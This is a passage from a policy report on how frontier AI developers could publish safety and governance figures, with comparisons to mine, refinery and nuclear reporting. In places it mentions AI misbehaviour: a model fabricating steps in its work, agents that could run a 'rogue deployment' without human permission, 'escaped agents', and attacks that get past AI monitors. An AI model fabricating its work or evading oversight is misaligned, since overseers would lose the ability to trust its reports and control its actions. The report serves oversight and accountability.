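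The internal-model share is easy to manipulate because its definition is loose. The question in Charnock and colleagues' table contrasts internally deployed models with all others, but their explanation contrasts them with public models. Under the second definition, a company could cut its share from 80% to almost nothing by releasing the model its agents already use, even if the agents kept doing the same work.

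The choice of unit also affects the reported share, since the proposal allows computing operations, GPU-hours or tokens of text. If an internal model uses three times as much computing per token as the company's other models and processes half of all tokens, its share is 50% measured in tokens and 75% measured in computing. A company could also schedule a large experiment outside the month being measured. A fixed unit, one definition and an average over the full quarter would remove most of the company's freedom to influence the figure.

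Chan and colleagues rate computing figures as highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. A published total could show that automation was increasing without naming a company. But there are so few frontier developers that each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about its rivals.

### Reporting at release or every quarter

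Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, its July 2025 proposal for a transparency law, ties its main duties to deployment. A company would have to adopt a safety framework and name an officer responsible for it. The framework would have to be in place before the company deployed a model, and the company would have to publish a system card when it deployed the model or added a substantial new capability. It would have 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal doesn't require periodic reports, or system cards for models that stay inside the company. Anthropic's current policy on Risk Reports therefore goes further than the law it proposed.

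There are good reasons to require disclosure before deployment. A company that wants to start selling a model has a strong incentive to finish the required documents. Customers need the test results when they begin using the model, and a warning is most useful while the company can still delay the launch.

In August 2025, Greenblatt argued in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* that tying requirements to releases has large downsides. Launches are already complicated and rushed, so staff will finish whatever is blocking a launch on time, even if they do it badly, and safety researchers will lose time to the rush. Greenblatt also believes most of the risk probably comes from internal use, so a rule about releases would encourage companies and officials to focus on the wrong moment, as if a model were safe until customers could use it. Such a rule is also hard to apply to models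 that a company never releases. Outsiders most need to know about these models when they are far ahead of the public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate.

Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports or, as a second choice, reports within a set period, such as a month, after a release. The law could also require the quarterly report to cover an unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the public ones, once the company has used it for long enough. It could let companies delay publication by a few months so that they aren't forced to reveal future products.

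Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview supports part of this argument. Before allowing wide internal use, the company kept the model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during monitored use. Anthropic says this was partly because the short window led testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

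The company's other reasons have less to do with rushing. Many of the worst behaviours are rare and appear in long working sessions that are difficult to simulate. More time might not have revealed them before people used the model, so only a later report could have included them. But the review found early signs of other problems, including the model's tendency to fabricate steps in its work, and Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models.

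A quarterly report can't replace a test before launch, because it may arrive after the harm has happened. Customers also shouldn't have to wait three months for basic test results. A law could require a short document with those results at release and leave the full risk analysis to the next quarterly report. This would give developers more time for the full analysis, which suffers most from haste.

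### The safety buffer and faster progress

A company that reports quarterly will often be using models newer than those in its latest report. Greenblatt accepts this if progress is slow and steady and the company's safeguards have a buffer, meaning they are strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six. Evidence about an older model then remains useful for its successor.

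The buffer runs out sooner when progress speeds up. Suppose safeguards can handle six months of progress at the old pace, and each report describes the company's models as they were one month before publication. Just before the next quarterly report, the evidence is four months old. The last column below shows how often the company would have to report to keep its evidence within the buffer.

| Pace of progress | How long the buffer lasts | Longest interval between reports |
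|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 5 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 2 months |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 months | About 2 weeks |

At twice the old pace, the buffer runs out a month before the next quarterly report. This may be close to the situation at Anthropic, which privately estimated its speed-up from AI in the summer of 2026 at just under twofold. Greenblatt thinks that if progress became much faster still, companies could no longer maintain such a buffer. They would have to report more often, and because staff could not write a careful risk analysis every two weeks, some of the reporting would have to consist of figures that the company's systems collect automatically.

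Greenblatt also considers requiring disclosure before internal use begins, so that no one would need to rely on evidence about an older model. This would make the rush worse, because companies frequently train and adopt internal versions. Companies would also strongly resist publishing details of unreleased models. Confidential reports to a regulator would address that resistance but would not reduce the rush.

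### Reporting when the safety argument changes

Delaney and colleagues offer a more precise trigger than "significant change". They would have each developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It would cover harm by the AI itself and harm by employees or contractors who misuse it. For each, the developer would examine three things:

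- **Means:** whether the model or person has the ability to cause serious harm without detection
- **Motive:** whether the model or person is inclined to do so
- **Opportunity:** whether access controls and monitoring would leave an opening

If the risk from any of these rises, the developer has to update its safety case within 14 days. It also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one. The developer must write a full report after a major jump in ability. If little has changed during the quarter, it needs to provide little more than new figures and a statement that the old argument still holds.

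The table shows when the first report covering Mythos Preview would have been due under different rules, counting from the start of internal use on 24 February 2026.

| Rule | Date due |
|---|---|
| Within 14 days of a change that invalidates the safety case | 10 March |
| At the end of each calendar quarter | 31 March |
| When the company announces the model | 7 April |
| After 90 days, with no other trigger | 25 May |

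The 14-day rule would have required a report four weeks before the announcement, although the full version would have gone to a regulator and the public would have seen at most a redacted summary. A 90-day limit alone would not have required one until seven weeks after the announcement. The trigger would have been hard to dispute in this case because Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors. A company could more easily deny that a series of small changes had undermined its safety case, so the quarterly report is still necessary.

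Delaney and colleagues would also ask developers to report what share of known bad behaviours an AI monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms, which lists of safeguards don't show. Developers would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why any recommended evidence was left out. Information about insider threats, such as how the company vets staff, would go to regulators in a confidential annex because it could help a malicious employee.

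The weak point of Delaney and colleagues' proposal is its safety standard, which would let a developer argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. If public models become more dangerous each year, internal models can too and still meet the standard. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company could use disclosures about weaker rivals to justify its own practices. An absolute measure, such as the monitor's detection rate, would make a gradual decline in safety easier to see.

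### A trial with four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies' internal models was a trial of reporting by company instead of by model release. It covered the AI agents in use between mid-February and mid-March 2026, with the evidence organised by means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such a deployment very hard to stop. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

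Any of the four companies could have left without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. This undermines one of the main advantages of a regular schedule, because readers can notice a missing report only if they know which companies were supposed to take part. A future assessment could avoid this by publishing the list of participants at the start. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

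### The risk that companies stop looking

Companies that must regularly publish what they learn about their internal governance may avoid examining it closely, so that they have nothing unfavourable to publish. METR raised this worry in a June 2025 post, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, as Charnock and colleagues report.

The danger is greater for some figures than for others. A company would record how much computing its models use anyway, because it needs that figure to run its business. But it can choose not to stress-test a monitor, search old logs for incidents or check reviewed code for defects.

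Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping some outside reviews confidential, so that companies fear them less. This may produce franker reviews, but the public could not tell a good result from a bad one. They also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a record that regulators can later check against what happened. The disputes over safety thresholds suggest otherwise, because a written record did not settle them.

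It would help to have outsiders do some of the searching, because the company would have less control over how thorough it is. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Companies should also have to report how much they searched. If one developer ran 200 attacks on its monitors and 12 succeeded, and another ran none, a count of failures would make the second look better. If the companies also reported the number of attacks, readers could see that 6% of attacks succeeded at the first and that the second had provided no evidence about its monitors.

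## OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board: evidence that oversight is operating

Developers control how hard they look for their own problems, and some have set up bodies that are supposed to hold management to account. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Meta has an Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Meta's social networks rather than on AI models but has reported on its own work since 2021. All three bodies have substantial formal powers, but there is little evidence that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust uses them.

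### Signs that a body is working

A company can easily publish the names of an oversight body's members, the number of empty seats and the dates of its meetings. These details can show that a body has lapsed, for example if it has not met for months, but they reveal little about how well an active body restrains management, because it might approve everything management proposes.

Decisions are more informative, as long as the body also publishes how many matters came before it. A committee that delayed two releases out of four has behaved very differently from one that delayed two out of 40. A count of zero is hard to interpret even then, because the committee may be timid, or staff may have fixed problems early because they expected it to object. Two other useful figures are how often management overruled or ignored the body, and how many days passed between staff noticing a serious problem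 and the body hearing of it.

### What OpenAI's committee may do

OpenAI's board created a safety committee in 2024 to make recommendations, and its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the board turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

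In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the safety committee part of the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt even a release that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to earn. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

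The agreements also created reporting duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is the source for the Delaware duty in the table.

| What OpenAI must provide | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report on progress towards its mission | The public | At least once a year |
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right | California | Promptly, with any material amendment |
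| Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | California | In advance |
| Meetings with nonprofit directors | California | Twice a year |
| Meetings with senior company managers | California | Every quarter, or more often as needed |
| Notice of a change of control, a new mission or a cut in the nonprofit's rights | California | At least 21 days ahead |
| Notice of significant changes in corporate governance | Delaware | In advance |

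Only the yearly report has to be public, and the California agreement doesn't require that report to mention the safety committee. A report that described OpenAI's charitable grants and left out every safety decision would arguably comply.

### What is known about how the committee has used its powers

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for more data had held up a model "many other times". He reported no pushback from the company.

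This is evidence that the oversight is operating, and the campaigners accept it. But nobody has published the number of releases that the committee reviewed. Its two formal delays would be a fifth of the releases if it had reviewed ten by then, or a twentieth if it had reviewed 40. The formal count also leaves out informal delays, which by Kolter's account were more common.

| Measure | Public | Unknown |
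|---|---|---|
| Members | Names; the chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | Number of seats, which would reveal vacancies |
| Matters referred | The o1 model in 2024; the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in | Number of releases reviewed; whether earlier warnings reached the committee |
| Delays | Two formal requests, and others caused by questions | Which models, when, why and for how long |
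| Times overruled | The chair's testimony that there was no pushback | Whether the company met every request in full |
| Response time | Nothing | When staff told the committee about escaped agents, and when it replied |
| Staff | The members are part-time directors | Whether any employee works for the committee |

The break-in at Hugging Face, which came after Kolter's testimony, is the obvious test of the committee. OpenAI staff saw warnings in May, June and early July. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether the committee knew about the warnings in time to act. Publishing two dates would do much to answer this without helping attackers.

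Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, although the California agreement entitles it to free staff and resources from the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has the power to halt a release.

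The campaigners assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the states. They rated five as "compliant" and eight as "presumed compliant", generally because they knew of nothing to the contrary. They considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and left three open. So determined critics with legal training could confirm only a quarter of the list from public information. They had to presume compliance on the committee's approval right because the contract is not public. The September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority is not public either, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The statement also raises a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt the committee to favour speed.

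When Delaware and California signed, Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and both states wanted at least one more within a year. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and US government adviser who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano joined the committee and the nonprofit's board, and will observe the company's board without a vote. This seems to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two such directors, including the chair. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano.

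### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Trust works mainly by appointing directors. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust's first five members, including Christiano, had no financial stake in the company. They could choose and remove a share of its directors, and that share would grow over time to a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

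The Trust also has a role in safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company consulted the trustees on policy changes and sent them its reports on models' abilities and safeguards before a release. None of the other 11 companies in the paper described a clear oversight body outside its board. Under the current policy, the Trust can also request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and some reports need its approval.

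The Trust has publicly used its main power, which is to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. There is no similar public record of its advisory work. To judge that work, an outsider would need to know how often the trustees meet, how long they have to read a report before a release, whether they have ever objected, and what Anthropic did next. A yearly statement that the Trust had requested no outside reviews would also be informative, because the policy gives it the right to request them and readers could then ask why it had not.

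### Meta's Oversight Board and its implementation rate

Meta's Oversight Board produces much more activity that can be counted than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. Users can appeal to the Board when they disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and the Board picks a small number of cases to review. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board's recommendations on wider policy are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

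Meta's Oversight Board began with quarterly transparency reports and also publishes annual ones. They give the number of appeals and rulings, how often the Board overturned Meta, how many of its questions Meta answered, and what happened to each recommendation. In 2021 the Board received more than a million appeals, decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14 of them, or 70%. Because the Board took fewer than one appeal in 50,000 and looked for difficult ones, that figure is not Meta's error rate. It shows that the Board was willing to disagree with the company that created it. No published figure shows the same for OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust.

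The Board's follow-up on its recommendations is the practice most worth copying. The Board assesses Meta's progress itself instead of accepting Meta's assessment. It uses published information to separate recommendations that Meta has demonstrably carried out from those that Meta only reports having carried out or describes as work it already does. In its annual report for 2022, the Board counted 191 recommendations up to early April 2023 and found that Meta had fully or partly implemented, or reported progress on, around two-thirds of them.

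Two-thirds of 191 is about 127, but "reported progress" could include a project that Meta never finishes. The table shows how much the rate changes with the definition. The total of 191 and the middle row come from the Board. The other rows use invented figures, assuming that 50 of the 127 were only in progress and that Meta described 30 of the remaining 64 as work it already did.

| What counts as implemented | Recommendations | Share of 191 |
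|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly carried out | 77 | 40% |
| The same, plus progress reported | 127 | 66% |
| The same, plus work that Meta says it already does | 157 | 82% |

Meta's conduct is identical in all three rows. A company could raise its published rate without changing its policies by answering more recommendations with "we already do this" or by announcing a first step on each one. The Board's stricter category is harder to inflate this way because it requires published proof, but it will miss changes that Meta made and can't show in public. An AI developer's committee could use the same categories for the safeguards it demands, although few outsiders can check whether a monitor is running, which is harder to verify than whether a post is back online.

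### Written governance and records of intervention

Most ratings of AI governance assess documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, scored how well 12 companies' frameworks describe who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits them and how the board oversees them. The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, Google DeepMind got 12%, and Cohere came last with 7%. A company that copied the best provision on every point would have scored 75%.

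| Developer | Governance overall | Board-level risk committee | Staff reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 90% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | 10% or less | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 75% |

The frameworks were weaker in other areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored highest on having such an executive, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though its policy did not make clear whether the officer makes decisions or challenges other people's.

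OpenAI's 90% for its board committee is based on a few sentences in its framework about what the committee may review and what the board may reverse, so the score would have been the same if the committee had never met. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed commitments, not practice, and that a company with a modest document may have strong internal controls. They also caution that G42, which scored higher than most of the leading developers, is further from the frontier and so faces less pressure to act on its promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to write.

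*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) shows how to separate evidence that oversight arrangements exist from evidence that they operate. The report, by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses governments in 24 countries on the principle that "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation". One indicator records whether a country has arrangements for suspending or withdrawing an AI system, or for having a person take over from it. Another records whether an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024.

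The grading puts each country in one of five tiers for its control over deployment. The top two tiers require both the arrangements and a record of intervening, so a country with every relevant law but no record of using one can reach only the third tier. About a fifth of the countries reached the top two.

Applied to companies, the same test would give OpenAI's committee credit for both its power to delay a release and its two formal requests. A committee with the power alone would rank lower. That could be unfair if its company never brings it an unsafe model, and it would reward committees for objecting needlessly. The test would also still rely on public evidence, and the assessment states that failing to find a record doesn't prove there is none. Developers can easily address this by publishing zeros, since an entry such as "No delays requested, 14 releases reviewed" is a much better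 record than no entry at all.

### Complaints from employees

An oversight body can act only on the information it receives, and some of the most important information will come from staff who disagree with their managers. Anthropic's framework scored 90% in the study because the company promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts that would stop staff from publicly criticising it over safety. G42 promised anonymous reporting and prompt follow-up. Microsoft and xAI described protections for people who report. OpenAI's framework scored 25% because it mentions a whistleblowing policy but contains no promise against retaliation.

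OpenAI appears to do better here than its score suggests. In 2024 it published its full policy on raising concerns, including a ban on retaliation, rather than just a summary in a framework. Employees and outsiders can check a full policy for details that a summary leaves out, such as who receives a complaint and what happens if the complaint is about that person.

Companies could also publish how many complaints they receive. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, so they should already have the number. But it is easy to misread, because few complaints may mean that little is wrong, that staff are afraid, or that they don't know the channel exists.

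If 40 employees of a company notice a serious safety problem in one year and 10% of them report it, the company receives four complaints. Suppose it then fixes many of its problems and wins its employees' trust, so that the next year only 20 notice a problem but 40% of them report it. The company now receives eight complaints, twice as many as before, even though half as many employees noticed a problem. A newspaper comparing only the number of complaints would wrongly report that safety had got worse.

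An anonymous staff survey can supply the missing information by asking whether people saw a serious problem and whether they reported it. The company can then publish the reporting rate, which in this example rose from 10% to 40%. It also helps to publish the share of complaints that investigators upheld and the typical time to a reply. A target for fewer complaints would be worse than no figure, because a manager can meet it by discouraging people from speaking up.

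### Publication and candour

The case for secrecy is stronger for these bodies' discussions than for most of what a developer measures. Directors may stop asking naive questions or admitting doubt if they expect the press to quote them, and staff may leave awkward test results out of their briefings. Lawyers also favor secrecy because frank minutes would help anyone suing the company.

This is a good reason to keep discussions private but a weak reason to withhold counts. Kolter told a court how often the committee had formally asked for a delay, but he did not reveal who had argued for what or anything about the models. Meta's Board goes further by publishing its reasons, including minority views, without naming the members who held them. Delaying publication can also protect candour. The US Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when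 they can no longer move markets.

If OpenAI had to publish even the number of formal requests for delay, the committee might make fewer of them and rely on the informal questions that already hold up many models. Counting every release that slipped after the committee raised a concern would prevent this, though there would be some argument over what caused each delay. OpenAI could publish the figure once a year, after the models concerned are out.

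Someone still has to check the published figures, and California's attorney general may be well placed to do so. The state should already have the contract that defines the committee's approval right, and OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter. The office could compare the figures with the committee's records and announce only whether they match, which would keep the committee's discussions private.

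## Safety statistics in mines, refineries, nuclear plants and self-driving cars

Few AI developers have published governance figures for long enough to show what happens once publishing them becomes routine. Regulators and investors have judged some other industries by their safety figures for much longer. The table shows how four reporting systems in the United States have worked.

| Industry | Main measure | How often companies report | Who checks |
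|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Citations for safety violations | Quarterly and yearly, and within four business days for the gravest orders | Federal inspectors, who issue the citations |
| Refineries, before 2005 | Injuries to individual workers | Yearly | Mostly the companies |
| Nuclear plants | 17 indicators, including unplanned shutdowns | Quarterly | Federal inspectors |
| Self-driving cars on test in California | Disengagements, when the car or its driver switches off self-driving | Yearly, until new rules in 2026 | Mostly the companies |

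### Mine records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about banks and financial markets. The section applies to mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. These owners must include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what the records cover, including citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths. A company can't omit an item just because the item is too small to matter to investors. It must also file a separate notice when an inspector issues an "imminent danger order".

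Nearly all of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines, had posted its records online since 2000, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) relies on this. Because the rule disclosed hardly any new facts, any improvement in safety after it would have to come from the same facts reaching more people, or different ones.

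The researchers compared changes after the rule at mines owned by SEC-registered companies with changes at mines owned by companies that don't report to the SEC. For example, if injuries had fallen by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of about 13%, from 92% of the earlier level to 80%. The results below come from an earlier version of the study, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016). The figures for citations and injuries cover 2002 to 2013, while the productivity figure covers only coal mines and uses data from 2006 onwards.

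| Outcome | Change at SEC-registered companies' mines, relative to other mines |
|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | Down 11% |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | Down 13% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | Down 7.1% |

The fall in injuries amounts to roughly two fewer serious injuries a year for every 1,000 full-time miners. The fall in productivity cost only about 0.9% of revenue. The researchers assumed that a miner earned $25 an hour and dug four tons of coal an hour, worth $50 a ton, so wages were 12.5% of revenue before that share rose by 7.1%.

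Citations could also have fallen because inspectors went easier on companies that now had more to lose. Companies had to report only severe citations, so a lenient inspector could have helped by writing up a severe violation as a minor one. Minor citations would then have risen, but they fell too. Severe citations fell somewhat more, though the difference was not statistically significant, so inspectors may still have been slightly lenient.

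The injury figures depend on what companies report. Claims Journal's *Agency Says Mine Injuries Underreported* (2014) describes a federal audit that called for better data on how often mines fail to report injuries. The audit found that most citations for failing to report led to an average penalty of $100. Christensen and colleagues reduced the problem of underreporting by counting only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, which are harder to hide.

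Public anger after the 2010 disaster might also explain the difference, if it put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at 2006, when Congress responded to another mining disaster by passing a safety law that covered every mine. Listed and private companies responded to that law in the same way, which makes it more likely that the financial reports caused the difference after 2010.

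Repeating public facts may have helped because the government website was hard to use. It often listed mines under subsidiaries' names, and nobody published a full list of the mines each company owned. A financial report combines the record for the whole company, and senior executives have to certify it. After the rule, a company's shares fell by an average of 0.7% in the five trading days after an imminent danger order, whereas they had barely moved when the news appeared only on the website. The 0.7% drop was not statistically significant at the usual level. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in a company filing as when it appeared only on the website.

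The mine result suggests that AI developers' existing disclosures could have more effect if they were published elsewhere. A reader now has to assemble a developer's record from dozens of system cards, one for each model, and some important admissions are deep inside them. A yearly total for the whole company, in a document that its chief executive signs, might change behaviour without revealing anything new. But the mining companies were repeating a government inspector's findings, while an AI developer would mostly be repeating its own account. *Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the mine result applies to other disclosures.

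The rule may change. *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (Wang, 2026) lists an SEC commissioner's ideas for trimming company reports, including moving mine safety information from the quarterly report to a separate filing. The information would still be public, but if the study is right, it would do less good in a filing that fewer people read.

### Low injury rates before the Texas City explosion

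On 23 March 2005, contractors at BP's refinery in Texas City went to a lunch in honour of their excellent injury record, and shortly after they returned to their trailers, the refinery exploded (Insurance Journal, 2012). The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in losses, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

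Workers had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up part of the refinery. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet because the gauge covered only the bottom of the tower.

BP's management was relying on injury rates, which had a similar flaw. After the explosion, the company set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. BP had greatly improved its injury rates and took this as a sign that it was also controlling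 process hazards.

The injury rate and the risk of a major accident can change independently. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 employees has 20 injuries a year. It gives everyone better boots, and injuries fall to ten. In the same year it postpones pipe inspections, and the chance of a major explosion rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The plant has become far more dangerous, but its injury rate has halved and won't reflect the added danger unless an explosion happens.

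BP tracked some figures on process safety, but according to the Baker panel, it apparently didn't understand or accept what they meant. BP combined the figures from all its refineries before they reached the head of its refining and marketing business, so an average could hide poor results at one plant. The panel thought staff had probably underreported incidents and near misses. It also criticised BP's safety audits for concentrating on whether the required systems existed instead of whether they worked. Ratings of AI developers' frameworks have the same limitation.

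The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998, even though the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. A misleading measure can therefore reassure a company and also lead inspectors to look elsewhere.

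### Leading and lagging indicators

The Baker panel told BP to use both leading and lagging indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as fires. A leading indicator, such as the share of safety alarms that engineers tested on time, measures the condition of the safeguards before anything goes wrong. Lagging indicators are easier to believe because a fire is plainly a failure. But a plant with few fires can learn little from counting them, and it can count a fire only after failing to prevent it.

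Leading indicators give earlier warning but are useful only if they predict accidents. They are also easier to manipulate. A manager with 40 overdue inspections can reduce that number to zero by doing the inspections or by moving their due dates.

The industry's main answer was a standard that the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published in 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers:

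| Tier | What it covers | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | A model breaks into another company's systems |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A model reaches an outside system but does little harm |
| 3 | Near misses, such as an emergency valve having to open | A model gets past one control and another stops it |
| 4 | The upkeep of safeguards, such as overdue inspections | Share of monitors tested on schedule |

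The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that the first two tiers are suitable for national public reporting, while the third and fourth are for use inside each plant. The public therefore sees the lagging indicators but not most of the early warnings. This is partly reasonable, because plants choose fourth-tier measures to suit their own equipment, which makes the figures hard to compare, and staff may report more near misses if the press won't see them. But the Texas City explosion is a reason not to leave early warnings entirely to management. The Baker panel also recommended that BP hire an independent monitor for at least five years and that its board report publicly on process safety.

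BP now tracks figures such as fires, explosions, gas releases and overdue inspections. But it continued to value low injury rates after the panel's report, even though relying on them had already done it serious harm. In April 2010, executives from BP and its contractor Transocean flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to praise the crew for having had no injuries that led to lost working time. The rig exploded that day, killing 11 people. This isn't a fair test of the panel's recommendations, because the panel had examined only refineries and Transocean ran the rig.

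### Nuclear plants and their coloured bands

American nuclear plants report figures for a set of indicators to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), every quarter. According to the NRC's *PI Summary*, the agency regularly inspects plants to verify those figures, then combines them with its own findings to assess each plant. The results go on a public website, where each indicator has a colour.

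One indicator is the rate of unplanned shutdowns, which engineers call scrams. An automatic system or an operator shuts down the reactor quickly because something has gone wrong. A scram is a safety system doing its job, but each one puts stress on the plant and suggests a problem with equipment or people. The rate uses the past four quarters:

*Shutdown rate = unplanned shutdowns ÷ hours the reactor was running × 7,000*

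The NRC chose 7,000 hours because a typical plant runs for about that long in a year. The rate determines the colour:

| Colour | Shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Routine inspections are enough |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | The NRC must take specific action |
| Red | More than 25 | The plant has lost an unacceptable amount of its safety margin |

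Three shutdowns in 8,400 hours of operation give a rate of 2.5, which is green. Three in 6,000 hours give a rate of 3.5, which is white. Four shutdowns in a year always turn the indicator white, because the rate would be 3.2 even if the reactor ran for every hour of the year.

In 2020 the Callaway plant in Missouri had three unplanned shutdowns and ran for fewer hours than normal. GlobalSpec reports that the NRC moved it to a category with extra inspections. With three shutdowns, the plant must have run for less than 7,000 hours to move from green to white. One fewer shutdown, or a few more weeks of operation, might have kept it green. Whether an indicator near its threshold crosses it depends a good deal on luck, so it makes sense that a white result leads to extra inspections rather than a fine or a closure.

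According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the threshold between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had outperformed in the past. The higher thresholds mostly reflect estimates of risk, and the NRC left some of them out where it could not tie an indicator to risk data. AI developers and regulators could also omit higher thresholds that they cannot base on risk data. They could still set the first threshold without knowing how dangerous any company is, because it only has to identify companies that look unusual.

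The NRC also discloses whether a security indicator or finding is green or worse than green, but withholds details that could help an attacker, as its *Performance Indicators* explains. An AI developer could report the state of its monitoring in the same way. A rating of "worse than green last quarter" would give customers a reason to ask questions without showing hackers where to look.

### Whether plants manage to the indicator

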